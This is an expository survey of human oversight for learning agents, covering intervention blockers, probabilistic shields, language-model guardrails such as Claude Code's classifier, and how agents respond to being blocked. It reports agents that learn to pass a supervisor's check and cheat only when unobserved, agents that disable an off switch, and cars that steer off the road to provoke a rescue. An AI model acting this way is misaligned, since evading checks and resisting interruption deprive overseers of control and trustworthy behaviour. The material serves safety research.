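*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents whose errors come in clusters, whereas the danger discussed so far has come from a single event. In one example, a coding agent tried to open a file at the wrong location, although an earlier search had found the right one. It later claimed that part of the setup was missing, although it had already seen the code for it.

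Their model, called a Hawkes process, raises the expected rate of incidents after each one:

incident rate now = baseline rate + sum of the fading effects of past incidents.

For example, suppose the baseline rate is one incident per hour, and each incident raises the rate by two per hour, an increase that halves every 30 minutes. The first incident raises the rate to three per hour. If no other incident follows, the rate falls to 1.5 per hour 60 minutes later.

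The evidence from real agents concerns only prediction. Yan and colleagues compared models with and without incident history on runs not used to fit them. They scored each model by log likelihood, which is higher when the model gave more probability to what happened.

| Held-out data | Gain from incident history | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Coding sessions, timing of incidents | 10.0 | 3.0 to 17.6 |
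| Coding sessions, timing and type | 15.3 | 6.1 to 25.2 |
| Benchmark runs, failure at each decision (per 1,000 decisions) | 4.2 | 1.9 to 7.0 |

The coding test covered 78 sessions with 52 incidents. The gain in timing was about 0.19 per incident, equivalent to the model with history giving each incident about 21 per cent more probability. Yan and colleagues call the analysis exploratory because their incident labels are provisional and they tried other versions of the model before settling on the final test. The gains don't show that correcting one error prevents the next, since history may predict errors because some tasks are harder than others.

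The rest of the model is assumed. An agent is either human-directed or autonomous. Human checking makes past incidents less likely to cause new ones, but the model penalises both the human's time and each switch. The controller sets the rate of switching but not the exact moment of a switch. At a rate of two an hour, the average wait is 30 minutes, and the chance of a switch within 15 minutes is 39 per cent. Yan and colleagues say that this is not an emergency stop, and that a critical incident may need an immediate override outside the model.

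They trained a policy in a simulator built on these assumptions. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Policy | Starts autonomous | Starts under human direction |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, with incident history | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Learned, without the timing of incidents | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| Always autonomous | −98.1 | |
| Always human-directed | | −96.0 |

A learned policy that used incident history to switch control between the human and the agent did better than leaving either in charge throughout. Without the timing of incidents, the learned policy did worse than leaving the human in charge throughout. The result may depend on the training method, because the same history did not improve performance with two other learning algorithms.

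The policy depended heavily on the assumed numbers. When it started in the autonomous regime, the human was in control 0.9 per cent of the time if past incidents had half their usual effect, 46.4 per cent at the usual effect and 73.6 per cent at one and a half times that. Raising the fixed cost of human control from 75 to 125 per cent of its usual level cut the human's share from 76.0 to 13.7 per cent. A company would have to measure these quantities before using such a policy to decide when to take back control.

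At the blind crossing, the odds are known and one car doesn't affect the next, so a crash is no reason to expect another. Taking control from the robot after a crash makes sense only if the crash casts doubt on the 1 per cent figure or has damaged the robot.

### Giving control back

If the same threshold is used for handing over control and returning it, small errors in the risk estimate can make control switch back and forth. Suppose the threshold is 0.10 per cent and successive estimates are 0.09, 0.11, 0.08, 0.12, 0.09, 0.11 and 0.05 per cent. Control switches six times. If the robot gets control back only below 0.06 per cent, control switches twice. If each switch deducts 1 point, the lower return threshold saves 4 points.

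*LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) tested this idea on robots that learn by imitating a supervisor. The robot hands over control when it predicts that its action would differ too much from the supervisor's. While the supervisor is in control, the robot compares the actions it would take with the supervisor's actions, and it takes control back only when the difference falls below a second, lower threshold.

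Using two thresholds and adding random variation to the supervisor's actions during training reduced switches by about 60 per cent on three simulated tasks, compared with a method that used one threshold. A real robot that handled fabric also switched 60 per cent less. However, each intervention can last longer. On a simulated fabric-smoothing task, the supervisor performed more actions in total, even though control switched less often. A wide gap between the thresholds is therefore most useful when switching takes a lot of time compared with acting.

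Even with two thresholds, the robot can get control back too early. When an operator halts the traffic, the risk at the crossing falls from 1 per cent to almost zero, which is below any sensible return threshold. If the robot then gets control back and the operator lets the traffic go before the robot has crossed, the risk returns to 1 per cent and the robot has to call again. The return rule should therefore use the risk the robot would face without the operator's help.

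A robot can also regain control by showing that it has improved. In *UniIntervene++*, the learning policy regularly works without assistance for a short period. This period gets longer after several good attempts and shorter after a safety failure. On a ring-moving task, the policy's success rate rose from zero to 88 per cent, and its share of control rose from 36 to 91 per cent.

That works for skills, but a trial crossing would expose a driver to the full 1 per cent risk and reveal almost nothing, since even a reckless robot usually gets across. After a handover at the wall, the robot should get control back once it is safely on the far pavement or on the detour.

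## Human blockers that stop catastrophic actions during training

A robot that is still learning constantly makes trial crossings. Suppose it starts out knowing nothing about traffic. It earns +10 for every safe crossing and learns about the −500 penalty only when a car hits it, which takes 100 crossings on average. Until then, all its experience favours crossing.

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) argues that model-free reinforcement learning has a basic flaw. The agent learns directly from rewards without building a model of its surroundings, so it learns to avoid a disastrous action only by trying that action or a similar one. It can make some of these attempts harmlessly in a simulator, but for many tasks nobody can simulate people accurately enough. An agent can also start by copying a human, but it may pick up dangerous behaviour as it continues to learn.

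Human Intervention RL (HIRL) puts a human between the agent and its environment to stop catastrophic actions. An action is catastrophic if the human considers it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. For example, hitting a pedestrian is catastrophic for a car that is learning to drive, but driving too slowly is not.

### From a human to a trained Blocker

HIRL works as follows:

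1. At each step, the human sees the current state and the action that the agent proposes.
2. If the action is catastrophic, the human blocks it and sends a safe action to the environment instead. The agent receives a penalty in place of its usual reward.
3. The system stores every state and proposed action, along with a label that shows whether the human blocked it.
4. These labels train the Blocker, a classifier that imitates the human's decisions. The human keeps watching until the Blocker does well on examples held back from its training.
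5. The human then retires, and the Blocker checks every action from that point on.

The Blocker stays on permanently because the agent may still explore at random or forget what it has learned. The same Blocker can also be used with a different agent, since it takes only states and actions as input.

The Blocker gives each proposed action a score between 0 and 1 and blocks the action if the score exceeds a threshold. Saunders and colleagues wanted it to miss no catastrophes, even if it also blocked many harmless actions. They suggest starting with a very low threshold and raising it until the agent can learn the task. The final threshold therefore depends on how much blocking the agent can still learn with, and nobody has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

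### Three Atari games

Saunders and colleagues tested HIRL on three Atari games and designated one outcome in each as catastrophic. For the first 4.5 hours, a human watched every frame of a slowed-down game. The Blocker then took over for 12 to 24 hours at normal speed.

| Game | Catastrophe | What replaces a blocked action | Catastrophes with HIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | Moving up | None |
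| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | The same action without firing | None |
| Road Runner | The agent dies on level 1 | Another choice by the agent | 0.0001 deaths per frame |

Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. In Pong and Space Invaders, HIRL prevented all catastrophes and the agents still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe attempted by several agents it had not been trained on, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden area.

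In Road Runner, HIRL cut the death rate fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. At the lower rate, an agent would still die about 1,000 times in 10 million frames.

An earlier version of the Road Runner Blocker did much worse because the agent reached situations late in training that the Blocker misjudged. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mislabeled frames among the 20,000 used to train it, and the retrained Blocker reduced the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. The labeling mistakes came from the human oversight phase, so a Blocker can learn errors made by the human it imitates.

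Saunders says in *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020) that in many domains the human may never be able to hand over oversight completely. If the agent meets some situations only late in training, the human has to watch throughout or return whenever the system detects something new.

### Penalties without blocking

To find out whether blocking was necessary, Saunders and colleagues trained other agents that were penalized for catastrophes but not blocked from causing them. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the most an agent could earn in a whole game, so an agent could not gain by causing a catastrophe. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but they never stopped causing them in any of the three games.

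One possible cause was that the agents chose their actions partly at random. Another was catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network forgets what it learned earlier as it trains on new experience. An agent that has avoided a danger for a long time gets no new examples of it, and may have to repeat the mistake to relearn how to avoid it.

Saunders and colleagues separated the two causes in Pong by switching off a trained agent's learning, its randomness, or both, and counting the catastrophes it attempted while the Blocker protected it.

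| Attempted catastrophes per game | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| Some random choice of actions | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness alone didn't help, but switching off learning reduced the attempts in both rows. This is good evidence for forgetting, because a network that has stopped changing can't forget. A trained agent may still be unsafe after freezing, though. While the agent was learning, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3, so the result could depend on when it is frozen.

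### How much human time a Blocker needs

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human's working time as

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time needed to label one observation, N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs, and ρ is the number of observations the human must watch for each of those examples. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, so C was about 4.4 hours.

The estimate depends heavily on how often the agent misbehaves, and a better-behaved agent makes its Blocker harder to train. Once the Pong agent had learned to avoid the forbidden area, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the human had started with an agent that already behaved this well, collecting 120 examples would have taken about 110 days of continuous labelling.

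An agent can also start avoiding some dangerous situations before humans have labelled enough examples of them. In Space Invaders, the agent responded to blocking by staying at the left edge of the screen, where it rarely had a chance to shoot the other barriers. Saunders and colleagues estimated that labelling enough examples would have taken 70 hours, so they started some games with the agent in the centre or on the right.

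Other games have no such shortcut. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges it could fall from. Even at a tenth of a second per frame, a human would need nearly a year of eight-hour days to watch every frame.

In *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019) tried to get a good Blocker from fewer labels. Their agent first learned a model of its environment and used it to plan. They then used its best runs to give an ordinary learning agent a head start. The human blocked actions for at most 1,000 steps, which would take about 13 minutes at the Pong labelling speed. The table shows the number of catastrophes during training on two small grid worlds.

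| Agent | GridWorld, no Blocker | GridWorld, Blocker | Island Navigation, no Blocker | Island Navigation, Blocker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 162 | 54 | 188 | 157 |
| With a learned model | 49 | 7 | 100 | 22 |

On Island Navigation, the Blocker trained with the learned model caught every dangerous action in a held-out test, yet the agent had 22 catastrophes. A perfect test score doesn't guarantee safety if the agent later behaves differently from the one that produced the test data.

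### What a yes-or-no label leaves out

In the Atari games, the human could see the catastrophe coming. A Pong paddle just above the forbidden area will enter it if it moves down, so the human doesn't have to estimate the odds. At the blind crossing, an operator watching the robot's video feed sees the same wall before a crash as before a safe crossing. The operator can therefore only block every crossing or none, and either way the label records a decision about risk. The Atari results show that a classifier can learn to recognise visible danger, but they provide little evidence about irreducible risk.

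The Blocker's score estimates how likely the human is to block an action, not how likely a crash is. If the operator blocks every blind crossing, a perfect Blocker gives crossing a score of 1, even though the chance of a crash is 1 per cent. If a second operator works half the shifts and allows every crossing, the score is 0.5. With a low threshold, the Blocker would then apply the cautious operator's rule on every shift, even though nobody chose that policy.

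Labels based on outcomes would produce a different score. In *WebGuard* (2025), annotators rated actions on websites as safe, low-risk or high-risk, and could revise a rating after seeing what the action did. This makes sense for a button that always does the same thing, but at the crossing it would mark 99 of every 100 crossings as safe. A classifier trained on enough of these labels would score crossing at about 0.01, which is the true crash rate, but the company would still have to decide whether to accept that risk.

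Collecting outcome labels would also do far more harm. Suppose one decision in 1,000 is a proposal to cross at a blind wall. If the operator labels proposals, ρ is 1,000, and collecting 120 examples takes about 27 hours at the Pong labelling speed. Using crashes as the labels would raise ρ to 100,000, so collecting the same number of examples would take 110 days, and cars would hit the robot 120 times.

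### Blocking by probability

A blocker can handle a 1 per cent crash risk only if it has an estimate of that risk and a limit to compare it with. Research on shields, which use a model of the environment to block unsafe actions, shows that the limit is hard to choose. Heck, Macák and colleagues explain in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) that a classical shield blocks any action that could lead to a bad state, however small the chance. Such a shield would block the crossing, and on a route with no perfectly safe option it might block almost every action.

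Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, proposed comparing each action with the safest one available. Their shield allows an action if

δ × risk of the action ≤ lowest risk available,

where δ lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value is stricter. The risk of an action is the chance of eventually reaching a bad state if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards.

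If the detour is perfectly safe, the lowest risk is zero, so the shield blocks the crossing at any δ above zero, even if the crossing's risk is one in a billion. If the detour has a 0.2 per cent risk, the shield allows the crossing when δ is 0.2 or less. If crossing is the only option, the shield always allows it, so the robot always has an action available. But the rule sets no upper limit on risk. With δ at 0.2, it would allow an action with a 50 per cent chance of disaster if the safest alternative had a 10 per cent chance.

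An absolute limit avoids that problem. Jansen and colleagues mention a taxi whose chance of a collision must stay below 0.5 per cent, which would rule out the blind crossing. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the two approaches. Its shield allows actions that can keep the risk over the next few steps below a fixed limit. If there are none, it allows only actions close to the safest. However, the shield doesn't track risk already taken, so it can't cap the risk of a whole day, and neither can any other limit on single crossings.

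Keeping a record helps, but Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can both guarantee a limit on total risk and leave every acceptable policy unchanged. Their argument also applies to the delivery robot. Suppose a coin toss sends the robot to either a north wall or a south wall, crossing at either one carries a 1 per cent crash risk, and the company allows a 0.5 per cent risk per trip. The robot may plan to cross at one wall and detour at the other, for a total risk of exactly 0.5 per cent, but it may not plan to cross at both, because its total risk would then be 1 per cent.

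When the robot reaches the north wall, the shield has no information about what the robot would have done at the south wall. Allowing crossings at both walls would exceed the limit, but blocking them at either wall would interfere with a plan the company would accept. The shield could allow crossings only at the north wall, which is as permissive as it can be within the limit, but the drivers on the north road would then bear all the risk.

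Heck and colleagues also designed shields that gradually allow more actions while keeping the guarantee. In their experiments, these shields were much more permissive than the alternatives, but building them can require a very large record of past situations.

### When the danger began many steps earlier

Saunders and colleagues chose only locally avoidable catastrophes, which the human could prevent just before they happened. Losing a point in Pong is not locally avoidable, because the decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames earlier. By the time the loss is obvious, the human may have no safe action left to substitute.

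*Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) tested this difference with a simulated puck that had to reach a target without entering a forbidden area. One puck could stop in a single step, while another needed 13 steps from full speed. A version of HIRL worked well with the first puck, but it could not reliably save the agent with the second or on three tasks with a robot arm or a four-legged robot.

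Their own method, MBHI, learns a model of how the environment responds and simulates the next few steps under the agent's current policy. Several Blockers score each simulated state, and if the highest average score reaches a threshold, a planner replaces the action. MBHI had almost no catastrophes with either puck and fewer than HIRL on the other tasks. Both methods used the same Blocker and the same way of replacing actions, so the comparison mainly tests the effect of looking ahead, although they also differed in their penalties and exploration.

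Looking ahead also made the labelling easier. The human only had to mark the obstacle, which took about 0.1 seconds per label, and the model identified which earlier actions led there. Oversight took three to five hours per task. Xu and colleagues reduced ρ by sometimes starting the agent near the obstacle and by hiding the penalty, so that the agent kept making mistakes. But they had to choose how far ahead to look in each task, which required some knowledge of its dangers.

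MBHI would still let the robot cross at the blind wall, because it blocked an action only when the predicted probability of catastrophe reached 0.96 or 0.99, depending on the task, and even a perfect forecast for the crossing would be 0.01. The block would also have to come while the robot was still on the pavement.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) uses a network to estimate the probability that a whole manoeuvre will finish safely. Crossing the road would be one such manoeuvre, with a 0.99 probability of finishing safely, so the system could decide at the kerb. On simulated navigation tasks, the method made training considerably safer than shielding one step at a time, with similar task performance.

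### Language models as blockers

A language model can act as a blocker without first learning from hours of human supervision, because its designers can describe the forbidden actions in words. The guardrail in *OSGuard* (2026) checks actions proposed by agents that operate computers. It uses the user's instruction and the current screen to classify each action as allowed, unrelated or unsafe. If it blocks an action, it explains why and the agent proposes another.

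Such a check can miss harm that appears later. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that changes a computer's main Python installation to get a project running. This solves the immediate problem but can break other services that depend on the old version. SafePred uses a language model to predict an action's immediate and later effects, and lists the safety policies the action would violate. If the resulting risk score is too high, the agent must revise its action and its plan.

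Chen and colleagues tested SafePred with an agent built on GPT-4o, an older model. The share of tasks without a policy violation, whether or not the agent finished them, rose from 87 to 99 per cent on one benchmark and from 54.8 to 97.6 per cent on another. The agent also completed more tasks. However, fixed rules calculate the risk score from the list of violated policies, so the score measures severity and cannot represent a probability such as 1 per cent.

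Later tests of this kind of forecasting were less encouraging. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared unchecked agents with agents whose actions had to pass a forecast-based check. The table gives scores out of 100 on office-style computer tasks.

| Agent's model | Safety, unchecked | Safety, checked | Completion, unchecked | Completion, checked |
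|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

Safety improved for all four models, but the checks used about six times as much text processing. On simulated household tasks, the share confirmed as completed safely rose for Gemini and fell for the other three models.

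Zhao and colleagues also reversed the forecasts for the Qwen agent, so that the system approved actions it had rated risky and blocked those it had rated safe. The safety score rose to 90.1, while task completion fell to 13.7. An agent that completes few tasks has few chances to break a rule, so a blocker's safety score means little without a measure of how much work it allows.

Several forecasting models also missed many more risky actions when predicting beyond the first step. Their overall accuracy stayed fairly stable because most actions are harmless, so missing the risky ones barely lowers it.

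*ProbGuard* (2025) is closer to what is needed for irreducible risk. It models an agent's behaviour as a chain of states with a probability for each transition, and uses this model to estimate the probability of a future violation. A principal could set a limit on that probability if the estimates were accurate for rare events.

### When the classifier is more attentive than the human

HIRL treats the human as the standard that the Blocker should match, but this standard may be low. Claude Code, a programming tool in which an AI model runs commands on the user's computer, originally asked users to approve each command. They approved 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

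Anthropic, which makes the tool, tested 1,053 paid software testers by replacing one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6 per cent of these commands, while a language-model classifier blocked 89 per cent. The testers blocked about 17 per cent early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than the owner of a real system. That doesn't easily explain why they got worse as the session went on. Anyone who trains a Blocker on several hours of human decisions should therefore check whether the later labels are as good as the early ones.

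The classifier makes mistakes too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a fast filter followed by a slower check of whatever the filter flags. On its own, the filter wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent of ordinary actions and missed 6.6 per cent of the dangerous ones in a set of 52 real cases. With the second check, wrong blocks fell to 0.4 per cent, but misses rose to 17 per cent. Saunders and colleagues instead accepted false alarms to miss as little as possible.

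In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For instance, it might take a request to tidy up some work as permission to overwrite the project's history. Predicting a command's effects more accurately would not fix this, because the error is about what the user has accepted.

After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. That user might approve almost everything, but people may pay more attention to unusual requests. When the tool shows users a whole plan instead of a single command, they reject it 39 per cent of the time. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

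## What an agent learns when its actions are blocked

In Space Invaders, blocking changed both where the agent stood and what it shot at. An agent learns from the results of its actions, but when a blocker steps in, some of those results come from an action the agent did not choose. The agent may learn to rely on the blocker, learn as if the blocker did not exist, or prefer places where the blocker doesn't intervene. Which of these happens depends heavily on the learning algorithm.

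### The chosen policy and the executed policy

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, describe this situation with a Modified-Action Markov Decision Process. It adds one function to an ordinary Markov decision process:

P_A(a | π, s) = probability that the agent executes action a in state s, given its policy π.

P_A turns the chosen policy π into the executed policy. If the robot always chooses to cross but an operator always sends it on the detour, the chosen policy is to cross and the executed policy is to take the detour. Because P_A depends on the whole policy, it can also represent a supervisor who checks how the agent would behave in other situations before letting it act.

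In an ordinary Markov decision process, several common learning objectives lead to the same best policy. Langlois and Everitt show that these objectives lead to different policies when something modifies the agent's actions.

Direct reward maximisation searches for the chosen policy with the highest average return. Evolution strategies do this by trying many policies and favouring those that score well. The blocker affects these scores, so the search accounts for its effects.

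Q-learning instead estimates a value Q for each action in each state, using the equation

Q(s, a) = reward + γ × average over next states s′ of [highest Q(s′, a′) over actions a′].

P_A appears nowhere in this equation. Its solution is therefore the same with or without a blocker.

A third algorithm, Sarsa, replaces the highest Q with the value of the next action. Langlois and Everitt distinguish two versions. Empirical Sarsa uses the action the agent executes next, so the agent accounts for later blocks but not for a block on its current choice. Virtual Sarsa draws the next action from the agent's chosen policy, so it ignores the blocker, as Q-learning does.

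### Three algorithms and two streets

Suppose an operator watches the blind crossing and stops 99 of every 100 attempts. A stopped robot has to wait before taking the detour, so its return is 1 instead of 2. The robot could also cross at a distant street with no operator, where the longer trip reduces the expected return to 1.5. Let γ be 1.

| Algorithm | Value it gives the supervised street | What the robot does | Average return |
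|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 4.9 | Goes there and tries to cross | 1.04 |
| Empirical Sarsa | 1.04 | Crosses at the unsupervised street | 1.5 |
| Direct reward maximisation | 2 | Goes to the supervised street and takes the detour | 2 |

Q-learning learns the value of crossing from the few attempts that the operator misses. These return 4.9 on average, so the robot keeps trying to cross and having to wait. Empirical Sarsa learns that trips to the supervised street usually end in a wait, so it avoids the operator. Direct reward maximisation learns that choosing the detour avoids the wait. But this robot would also go to the other street if crossing there returned more than 2.

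Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to the policy it would have had without blocking, provided that the agent executes every action in every state infinitely often. An operator who blocks every crossing violates that condition, so the robot's estimate of the value of crossing never changes. A robot that starts with an estimate of 10 keeps trying to cross forever, while one that starts at 0 settles on the detour. To learn the true value of crossing, the robot has to have some of the accidents that blocking is meant to prevent. With an operator who misses one attempt in 100, it would make about 1,000 crossings in 100,000 attempts, and about ten would end in a crash.

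The result also assumes that the robot records the action it executed. If it instead records the action it chose, "cross" gets a value of 1.04 and Q-learning picks the detour. Langlois and Everitt note that the algorithm then treats the blocker as part of the environment. This treatment works only when a block depends on what the agent chooses in the current state, so it doesn't cover a supervisor who inspects the rest of the policy.

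### Experiments with simulated supervision

Langlois and Everitt tested the algorithms on a task that the agent could do in a simulation or in reality. Both versions had a flaw that let the agent earn one extra point by cheating. Before the real task, a supervisor checked the agent's behaviour in simulation. If the agent cheated, the supervisor aborted the real task, with a penalty of 3 points. Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 training runs.

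| Algorithm | Learned behaviour | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Choose the real task and cheat in both versions | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Chooses the simulation and cheats in both versions | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Chooses the real task and cheats only there | 2.7 |

Completing the real task would have earned an average reward of 1.8. The evolution strategy earned the most because it learned to pass the check. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite earning low rewards, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

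The drawback of an algorithm that ignores interference with its actions is that it also ignores damage to itself, as two grid worlds showed. In one, a supervisor could interrupt the agent unless it first disabled an off switch. In the other, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which most of its moves were random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the switch.

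These problems are tiny, and the proofs cover algorithms that store a separate value for every state and action. Langlois and Everitt also tried REINFORCE, an early policy-gradient method, on a problem with a single decision. They found that it behaved unlike any of the other algorithms and left the explanation to later work. Many current systems use policy-gradient methods, so the table is a poor guide to what those systems will do.

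### An agent that never stops proposing the gamble

A robot that ignores the blocker will always need it. When the danger is visible, the robot might need the blocker only because it has more to learn. At the blind crossing it has nothing left to learn, because a risk-neutral robot is right that crossing has the higher average return. It will keep proposing to cross at every wall, and if the company removes the blocker, one crossing in 100 will end in a crash.

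An agent can also become dependent on the blocker when the algorithm treats it as part of the environment. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) studies a perfect filter, which replaces every unsafe action and no safe ones. It proves that an agent trained with such a filter can do as well as the best safe policy, as long as the same filter stays on afterwards. Safe here means zero probability of failure, so the filter would replace every blind crossing with the detour. If the replacement causes no delay, choosing to cross and choosing the detour both return 2, so the robot has no reason to learn to choose the detour.

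*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extended the theorem to contests in which both players act safely. In a simulated game between four-legged robots, its method won more often than eight other safe-learning methods, again with the training filter left on.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, tested what happens when the filter is removed. They trained a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight within limits on its position and speed. Each time the filter corrected an action, they applied a penalty proportional to the square of the correction's size. The table gives the drone's score for following the path, out of a maximum of 250.

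| Weight of the penalty | Score with the filter | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With a weak penalty, the drone could barely follow the path without the filter. A penalty of 10 removed this dependence with almost no loss in performance, although results without the filter varied widely between runs. The score measures only how well the drone follows the path, and even the drones with the heaviest penalty broke the limits when the filter was removed.

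### Agents that learn to be rescued

An agent that takes the human into account can learn to seek rescue. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, trained a simulated car whose human supervisor could take the wheel. The training signal reflected a mixture of the car's and the human's driving. Without a penalty for takeovers, a car near the edge of the road could learn to steer off it, because the human would then take over and drive well.

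*HAIM-DRL* (2024) reports the same behaviour in a similar system. The car succeeded on 2 per cent of its test drives without a mechanism to limit takeovers, and on 85 per cent with that mechanism but without a different component. *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (2021) describes cars that earned high rewards with a guardian but failed alone. To fix this, it limits how often the guardian intervenes, using a penalty whose weight adjusts during training.

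Li and colleagues' charge is

cost of a takeover = 1 − cosine of the angle between the agent's action and the human's.

The penalty is 0 if the agent's and the human's actions point the same way and 2 if they are opposite. A fixed penalty worked less well because people react late. By the time the human grabs the wheel, the agent may already be making a correction, which a fixed penalty would punish. For the same reason, the penalty applies only to the first step of each takeover.

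A delivery robot could overuse help in a less dramatic way. Suppose it can call the operator who halts traffic, which guarantees a return of 6, but each call takes up operator time worth 1 point. If the robot's reward doesn't subtract that point, it calls whenever the crash risk is above about 0.78 per cent. If the reward does subtract it, the robot calls only when the risk is above about 0.98 per cent. Between those two levels, the operator's time is worth more than the benefit of calling.

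### What a penalty for being blocked does

Penalizing an agent each time its action is corrected often helps in practice. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) compared ways of correcting unsafe actions on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, and found that such a penalty improved training. At the blind crossing, the penalty's effect depends on what the robot records and what the operator does.

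If the robot records executed actions, it assigns the penalty to the wrong one. When the operator stops it from crossing, it takes the detour and assigns the penalty to the detour. Its estimate for crossing stays at 4.9 while its estimate for the detour falls, so it favors proposing to cross even more.

If it records proposals, the penalty lowers the value of proposing to cross. The table assumes that the operator's response causes no delay.

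| Response to a proposal to cross | Average return before the penalty | Penalty above which the robot chooses the detour |
|---|---|---|
| Always orders the detour | 2 | 0 |
| Orders the detour on half of all shifts | 3.45 | 2.9 |
| Always halts the traffic | 6 | 4 |

In the first case, the robot learns to take the detour unprompted with even a tiny penalty. In the second, a small penalty fails because the lenient operator's shifts make proposing worthwhile. In the third, the company wants the robot to ask for help, so the penalty should equal the 1 point of operator time. A penalty of 5 would stop the calls and lose 3 points per crossing, because the robot would get 2 points instead of the 5 that a call is worth after subtracting the operator's time.

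The caution that a penalty teaches may also be temporary. If the company removes the operator and the robot keeps learning, any exploratory crossings will earn 4.9 on average, and the robot will start crossing again. An agent in Pong returned to the forbidden area partly because it forgot, but the robot would resume crossing because crossing scores higher on its objective. A robot trained to maximise CVaR at the 5% level would have no such reason to resume, provided that its estimates included the crashes.

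### Predicting takeovers without changing the reward

Penalizing operator takeovers in the reward makes the operator's habits part of the task. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents WHIRL, a system that keeps those habits separate from the task reward. WHIRL trains a robot arm with a 16-joint hand while an operator stands by with a pedal for taking over control. A world model, a network that predicts the results of actions, estimates four things one step ahead: the robot's next state, the reward, whether the attempt will end and the probability that the operator will take over.

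These predictions help to train the policy through an extra score:

score = reward − chance of ending − 0.4 × chance of takeover − disagreement among the model's predictions.

The chance of takeover affects only the policy's training, not the reward or the critic. Yin and colleagues separate them because takeovers reflect an operator's habits and attention as well as real danger. Including takeovers in the reward would change the estimated value of every earlier state. At the crossing, a critic trained without them could still estimate a return of 4.9 while the policy learned to avoid proposals that the operator usually stops.

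The tests took place with the pedal disabled, so they show what each policy could do without rescue.

| Task | Successes without the world model | Successes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 25 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Pick up a Lego piece | 23 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Pick and place | 18 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Pull a drawer | 15 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Open a drawer, fill it and close it | 12 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

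On the drawer-pulling task, the operator's share of steps late in training fell from 11.3 to 1.8 per cent. When Yin and colleagues set the weight on takeovers to zero, the need for help fell more slowly on both tasks where they tried this, which is good evidence that the prediction itself contributed. However, each method had only one training run per task, and the single operator knew which method was running.

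That operator took over only for visible problems, when the hand was about to leave its workspace or had lost its grip on an object. At a blind crossing, the model would learn the operator's rule about walls, as a Blocker does. Yin and colleagues warn that a more cautious or less cautious operator may require recalibration.

### Operators who are inconsistent

Even the same operator doesn't always intervene at the same moment in the same situation. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed two operators 100 videos of robot failures, five times each, and asked them to mark when they would intervene. More than half of the interventions differed in timing by over a third of a second. For one operator, 13 per cent differed by more than 3.3 seconds.

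GAINS includes interventions in the reward. The robot earns 10 points for a success and loses 1 for a safety violation or for the step just before an intervention. Because an inconsistent operator can cause the same action to produce different returns, two critics each predict 25 quantiles of the return. Training discards the highest predictions to limit overestimation. To act, the robot samples several actions and picks the one whose lower quantiles have the highest average, using quantiles up to the 50% or 70% level depending on the task.

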